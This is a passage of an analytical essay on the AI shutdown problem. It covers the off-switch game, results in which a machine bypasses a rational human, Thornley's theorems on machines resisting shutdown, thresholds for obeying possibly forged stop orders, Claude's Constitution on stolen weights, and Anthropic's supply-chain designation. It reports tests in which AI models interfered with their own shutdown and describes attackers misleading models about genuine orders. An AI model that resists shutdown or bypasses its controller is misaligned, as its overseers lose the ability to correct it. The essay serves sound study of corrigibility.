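In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a goal that would give a machine a positive reason to keep its off switch working. In their game, a machine considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human either allows it or presses the switch. The machine aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure how good the action is.

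Suppose a drone's software estimates that an attack has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its controller and a 20% chance of being worth −30, because civilians may have moved close to the target. Attacking at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A controller who knows the truth would allow the good attacks and stop the bad ones, so waiting for the controller's decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Waiting is therefore the drone's best option, even though the attack is probably a good one by its own estimate.

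Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

The result weakens if the controller makes mistakes. If he gives the wrong answer in a share *e* of cases, whether the attack is good or bad, then

value of waiting = 8(1 − e) − 6e = 8 − 14e

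and waiting beats acting at once only if *e* is below about 43%. A more confident machine is much less tolerant of error. If the software is 99% sure that the attack is good, it should wait only for a controller who errs less than about 3% of the time. If it is completely sure, any chance of error is a reason not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

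Overconfidence makes a machine hard to correct, but designers cannot solve this by making it as unsure as possible. A machine that is too unsure is not much use because it cannot identify which actions to propose.

The machine also has to be unsure about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a programmer's error in the machine's model of its goal can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown order. If a drone's programmer forgot that a tank crew might surrender, for instance, the software might be unable to interpret a stop order as evidence that the attack had become wrong.

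### Lightning, hijackers and silence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish a human who presses the switch from lightning that happens to trip it. Lightning carries no information about whether the action was good. If the machine's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, their result is

incentive to wait = variance × responsiveness − |expected value| × chance of a correction

Here variance measures the machine's uncertainty about the action's value. Responsiveness measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises. A correction is any answer that overrules the machine's best guess. Lightning has a responsiveness of zero, so the machine gains nothing by leaving itself open to it.

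Their game has no hijacker, but the same formula applies when there is one. An enemy would most want to stop the attacks worth most to the controller. This makes responsiveness negative, so a machine that knew it was dealing only with an enemy should never wait. In practice, the answers may come from either side. If the controller never errs but an enemy supplies 30% of the answers and always gives the wrong one, waiting in the drone example is still worth 3.8, more than the 2 from acting at once. If the enemy supplies half of the answers, waiting is worth only 1.

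The game also assumes that asking carries no penalty and that an answer always comes. Suppose an answer gets through with probability *r*, and the drone has a fail-safe default of treating silence as a refusal. Waiting is then worth 8*r*, so it beats acting at once only if more than a quarter of the answers arrive. A drone with a fail-deadly default, which asks first but acts on its own estimate after a silence, would average 2 + 6*r*. That average is higher, but the drone would carry out bad attacks whenever jamming blocked the controller's refusal.

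### When the machine sees what the controller cannot

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that the machine's best strategy can include bypassing even a perfectly rational human.

In their main example, an assistant helps someone delete files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and they are worth:

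| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where new code would crash the computer, and agree on version 2.0. This earns (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75, because old code now runs on version 1.0. The human would have refused it there, not knowing it would work.

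A commander and a drone can each have information the other lacks. The commander may know that a ceasefire is near, while the drone's camera shows that the "troops" in a courtyard are children. Garber and colleagues proved that if the machine can pass on everything it observes, the human can safely make all the decisions. Good video comes close to meeting that condition. A badly jammed link may carry a short stop order but no pictures, so the controller can still recall the drone but has to decide without seeing what its camera shows.

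Partial improvements can reduce deference. Garber and colleagues constructed cases in which, under the best joint strategy, the machine defers less when communication increases slightly, and others in which it defers less when the human learns more or the machine learns less. The extra information allows a better plan in which the machine sometimes acts alone.

These proofs assume that the machine and the human share exactly the same goals and understand the game perfectly, so they do not show how often a real machine should bypass its controller. A ruler may also prefer a machine that always asks and averages 1 to one that sometimes does not ask and averages 1.75, because asking could be worth far more than the difference if the machine's goals turn out to be slightly wrong.

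### Thornley's theorems and the dog

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) studied machines that can leave their own shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley proved three theorems, using "prefer" to mean only that a machine acts as if it ranked one outcome above another.

The first theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a machine that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers the press will try to cause it. The second suggests that a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third shows that the more patient a machine is, meaning the more weight it gives to later results, the more it will give up now to influence a press later.

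Suppose a shutdown 20 steps from now would reduce a machine's score by 10 points. If the machine values each step at 90% of the one before, it would give up at most 1.2 points today to prevent that shutdown. If it values each step at 99%, it would give up as much as 8.2. A month-long patrol needs a patient machine, but by this theorem a more patient machine also gains more by interfering with the shutdown button.

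Researchers have tried to build machines that might avoid the problem by breaking at least one of the theorems' conditions. One approach trains software to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, so that it gains nothing by staying on. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead treats the shutdown instruction as part of a game like Hadfield-Menell's and requires that blocking a shutdown always be worse than some alternative.

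Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Thornley's first theorem describes what a machine prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to stop can similarly change a machine's choice, because the request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and because a machine whose goals include respecting people's wishes would rather stop than carry on once asked.

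Thorstad is mainly concerned with machines that might cause a global catastrophe, and he accepts that his reply fails if such machines badly misunderstand what people want or are indifferent to it. Some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, though Thorstad considers the tests too limited to show how a model would act if the stakes were catastrophic. He also argues that training to prevent such interference can greatly reduce a system's performance, so designers should first establish how large the problem is.

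If a machine treats a stop request as evidence, a forged request gives it false evidence, so it needs a rule for how far to trust each request.

### How sure to be before stopping

A machine that receives a doubtful stop order can make two mistakes. It can ignore a genuine order or obey a forged one. Let *q* be the chance that the order is genuine, *H* the harm of ignoring a genuine order and *V* the loss from obeying a forgery. Ignoring the order costs *qH* on average, and obeying it costs (1 − *q*)*V*. The machine should obey when

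qH > (1 − q)V, which means q > V ÷ (V + H)

Suppose an attack drone is flying towards a city when it receives a stop order that may announce a ceasefire. If ignoring a real ceasefire would be nine times as bad as losing the mission, then *H* = 9*V* and the threshold is 0.1, so the drone should stop even if the order is probably forged. Now suppose an interceptor is chasing a missile that is about to hit a hospital. If giving up the chase because of a forged order would be four times as bad as ignoring a genuine one, then *H* = *V*/4 and the threshold is 0.8, so the interceptor needs much stronger evidence that the order is genuine before it stops.

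A controller who sets the threshold as low as 0.1 accepts that an enemy may use forged orders to stop up to nine missions for every genuine order that gets through. If that is too many, the controller needs a better way to tell genuine orders from forged ones, because raising the threshold would make the drone ignore genuine orders that matter more than the missions saved.

The threshold is higher for an order to attack, because obeying a forgery causes the harm *H* and ignoring a genuine order loses only *V*. The machine should obey when *q* is above *H* ÷ (*V* + *H*), which is 0.9 if *H* = 9*V*. The same drone should therefore stop on an order that is 10% likely to be genuine but attack a new target only on one that is at least 90% likely to be, so one password for all commands is a poor design.

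### What raises and lowers the odds

Authentication means checking that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, usually with a secret key. It changes *q* through the same rule that governs sensors and false alarms:

Suppose that 99% of genuine orders pass the check, and the rest arrive too damaged to verify. A strong check lets through one forgery in 1,000. If there is an even chance that the enemy has stolen the key, a forgery passes half the time. The chance that an order is genuine is then:

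| Stop orders that reach the drone | No check | Passed a strong check | Passed, but the key may be stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 genuine for every forgery | 90% | 99.99% | 95% |
| 1 genuine for every 4 forgeries | 20% | 99.6% | 33% |
| 1 genuine for every 40 forgeries | 2.4% | 96% | 5% |

An order that passes a strong check is believable even when forgeries are far more common than genuine orders, but most of that benefit is lost if the key may have been stolen. Well-designed codes are so hard to guess that the main weak points are likely to be stolen keys, captured consoles and disloyal officers.

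Jamming lowers *q* because it blocks the controller's orders but not the enemy's. If it stops nine out of ten genuine orders and none of the forgeries, it moves the drone from the second row of the table to the third. Without a check, the drone flying towards the city should then ignore the order, since 2.4% is below its threshold of 10%. With a strong check and a safe key, even the interceptor should obey.

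Past forgeries are also evidence. If eight of the last ten stop orders were false, a reasonable starting estimate is that the next one has a 20% chance of being real. An enemy can exploit this by sending many crude forgeries. Few of them need to work, because the aim is to make the machine or its operators stop believing real orders. A strong check largely defeats this tactic, because forgeries that fail the check are weak evidence about an order that passes it.

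The machine can also pause and ask for confirmation. If a pause causes a loss of *D* and settles the question, it is the best choice when *D* is smaller than both *qH* and (1 − *q*)*V*. With *H* = 9*V*, a pause is worth a loss of up to 0.9*V* when *q* is 10%, but only 0.01*V* when *q* is 99%. Asking is thus most valuable when the doubt is greatest. But severe jamming can both cause the doubt and block the answer.

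### A model that weighs the order itself

Somebody has to estimate *q*, *V* and *H*. The designer of a simple drone does this before launch by deciding how strict the check should be, and the software only compares codes. A general AI model, the kind behind chatbots and software agents, can read an order and the reasons given for it, and may in effect make the estimates itself.

This helps when an order carries a valid key but makes no sense, though it also creates new ways to fail. If *H* is really 9*V* but the model overestimates the value of its task tenfold, its threshold rises from 10% to 53%, and it will ignore many orders it should obey. An attacker who cannot forge a key might instead mislead the model into classifying a genuine order as forged, or into predicting that stopping would be disastrous.

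The American company Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) to train its Claude models. The document asks the model to be corrigible, but this does not mean obeying whoever has gained control of its weights, the stored numbers that make up the model. If the model has strong evidence that its normal chain of command is compromised, for instance because someone has stolen the weights, it should withdraw its help and become passive. It should still not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown and retraining.

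The passivity rule treats orders to stop and orders to work differently, which is consistent with the two thresholds. A thief can switch off a stolen copy, which does little harm, but should not be able to put it to work. But a thief will try to hide the theft, and a model that receives only text may be unable to determine whose computer it is running on. The thief can also retrain the stolen copy, and a model that does not resist retraining can lose the rule.

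Someone could also abuse the rule without stealing anything, by using convincing false evidence of a theft to make a model stop working for its rightful controller, much as a forged stop order grounds a drone. Requiring strong evidence makes this harder but gives a real thief more time to use the model.

In the version of *Claude's Constitution* online in late November 2026, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude but acknowledges that the model's behaviour may not always match that vision. The document is therefore evidence of what Anthropic wants rather than how its models behave. It covers the company's general-access models. Some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it, and a model built for an army could be one of them.

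### The supplier as a security risk

Corrigibility theory usually assumes that a machine's programmers are the people who should be able to correct it. An army that buys a model may disagree, because the programmers work for someone else.

The US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to relax contract terms that barred the department from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Notice & Comment, an American blog on administrative law, noted that the department used a rarely invoked law instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), whose title uses the department's newer name.

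*Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (Axios, 2026) reports that the government had argued Anthropic might shut off its AI at any time because of its "ideological" views. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted in *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

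A supplier that can only cut off access to a model has a veto, like the phone company that delayed Iran's shutdown. A supplier that can also change the model could, in principle, alter how it responds to the army's orders. The army could regard that as hijacking, even if the supplier considered it a safety correction.

The ruling is weak evidence that Anthropic would do either. The majority found it reasonable for the department to see a risk, a much lower standard than proof that the company had interfered with an operation or planned to. A month earlier, a federal judge in California had struck down a parallel designation. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that she found it was retaliation for the company's public criticism and that no credible threat supported it. The two designations rest on different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in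 its appeal brief, so the California ruling did not bind the appeals court. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The industry association CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct can now make a supplier a risk. The decision also gives suppliers who want military contracts a reason to give up their ability to correct a model after delivery. This could discourage a useful safety feature, since suppliers may be the first to discover a dangerous fault.

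An army could run a copy of the model that the supplier cannot reach, but it would have to find and repair faults itself. Alternatively, it could require both itself and the supplier to approve every change. Neither could alter the model alone, but either could block an urgent repair. A ruler who wants machines to enforce his promises has the same difficulty with the engineers who repair them.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

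Most of this theory concerns machines that might choose to resist correction. The drones flying in Ukraine are not known to do this. Soares and colleagues point out that a simple machine is easy to shut down with a button, and that the problem arises only when a machine can consider disabling the button or manipulating the people who press it. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that cannot prevent its own shutdown. A drone that misses a stop order probably has a jammed receiver or faulty software, and those problems call for engineering fixes.

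Becoming passive is also a much safer response for a chatbot than for a weapon. If a chatbot stops answering, the world usually stays much as it was, but a drone that stops flying falls on whatever is below, and an interceptor that breaks off lets its target through. Someone therefore has to choose in advance what action "stop" means for each weapon at each stage of its flight, such as turning away or diving into an empty field.

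Physical access differs too. A company can cut the power to a data centre that runs its model, and an enemy will struggle to jam a cable inside the building. A drone leaves its controller's physical reach within minutes. But a captured drone is one machine with limited fuel, whereas a thief can copy stolen model weights and run them for years.

Judgement helps less when there is little time to use it. A model working on a computer can often wait an hour for somebody to confirm a strange order. A drone that locks onto a target one kilometre away while flying at 100 kilometres an hour will reach it in 36 seconds. If the drone waits for confirmation and flies past the target, the effect may be the same as refusing the order.

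The comparison would become much closer if an army put a general AI model in charge of weapons. The model could misjudge or refuse an order, as well as fail to receive one. Anthropic's constitution does not require Claude to actively participate in projects it finds morally abhorrent, even if its legitimate chain of command orders it to. If a weapon ran on a model with that rule, a ruler who had replaced his soldiers because they might refuse to fire on a crowd could face the same refusal from the machine.
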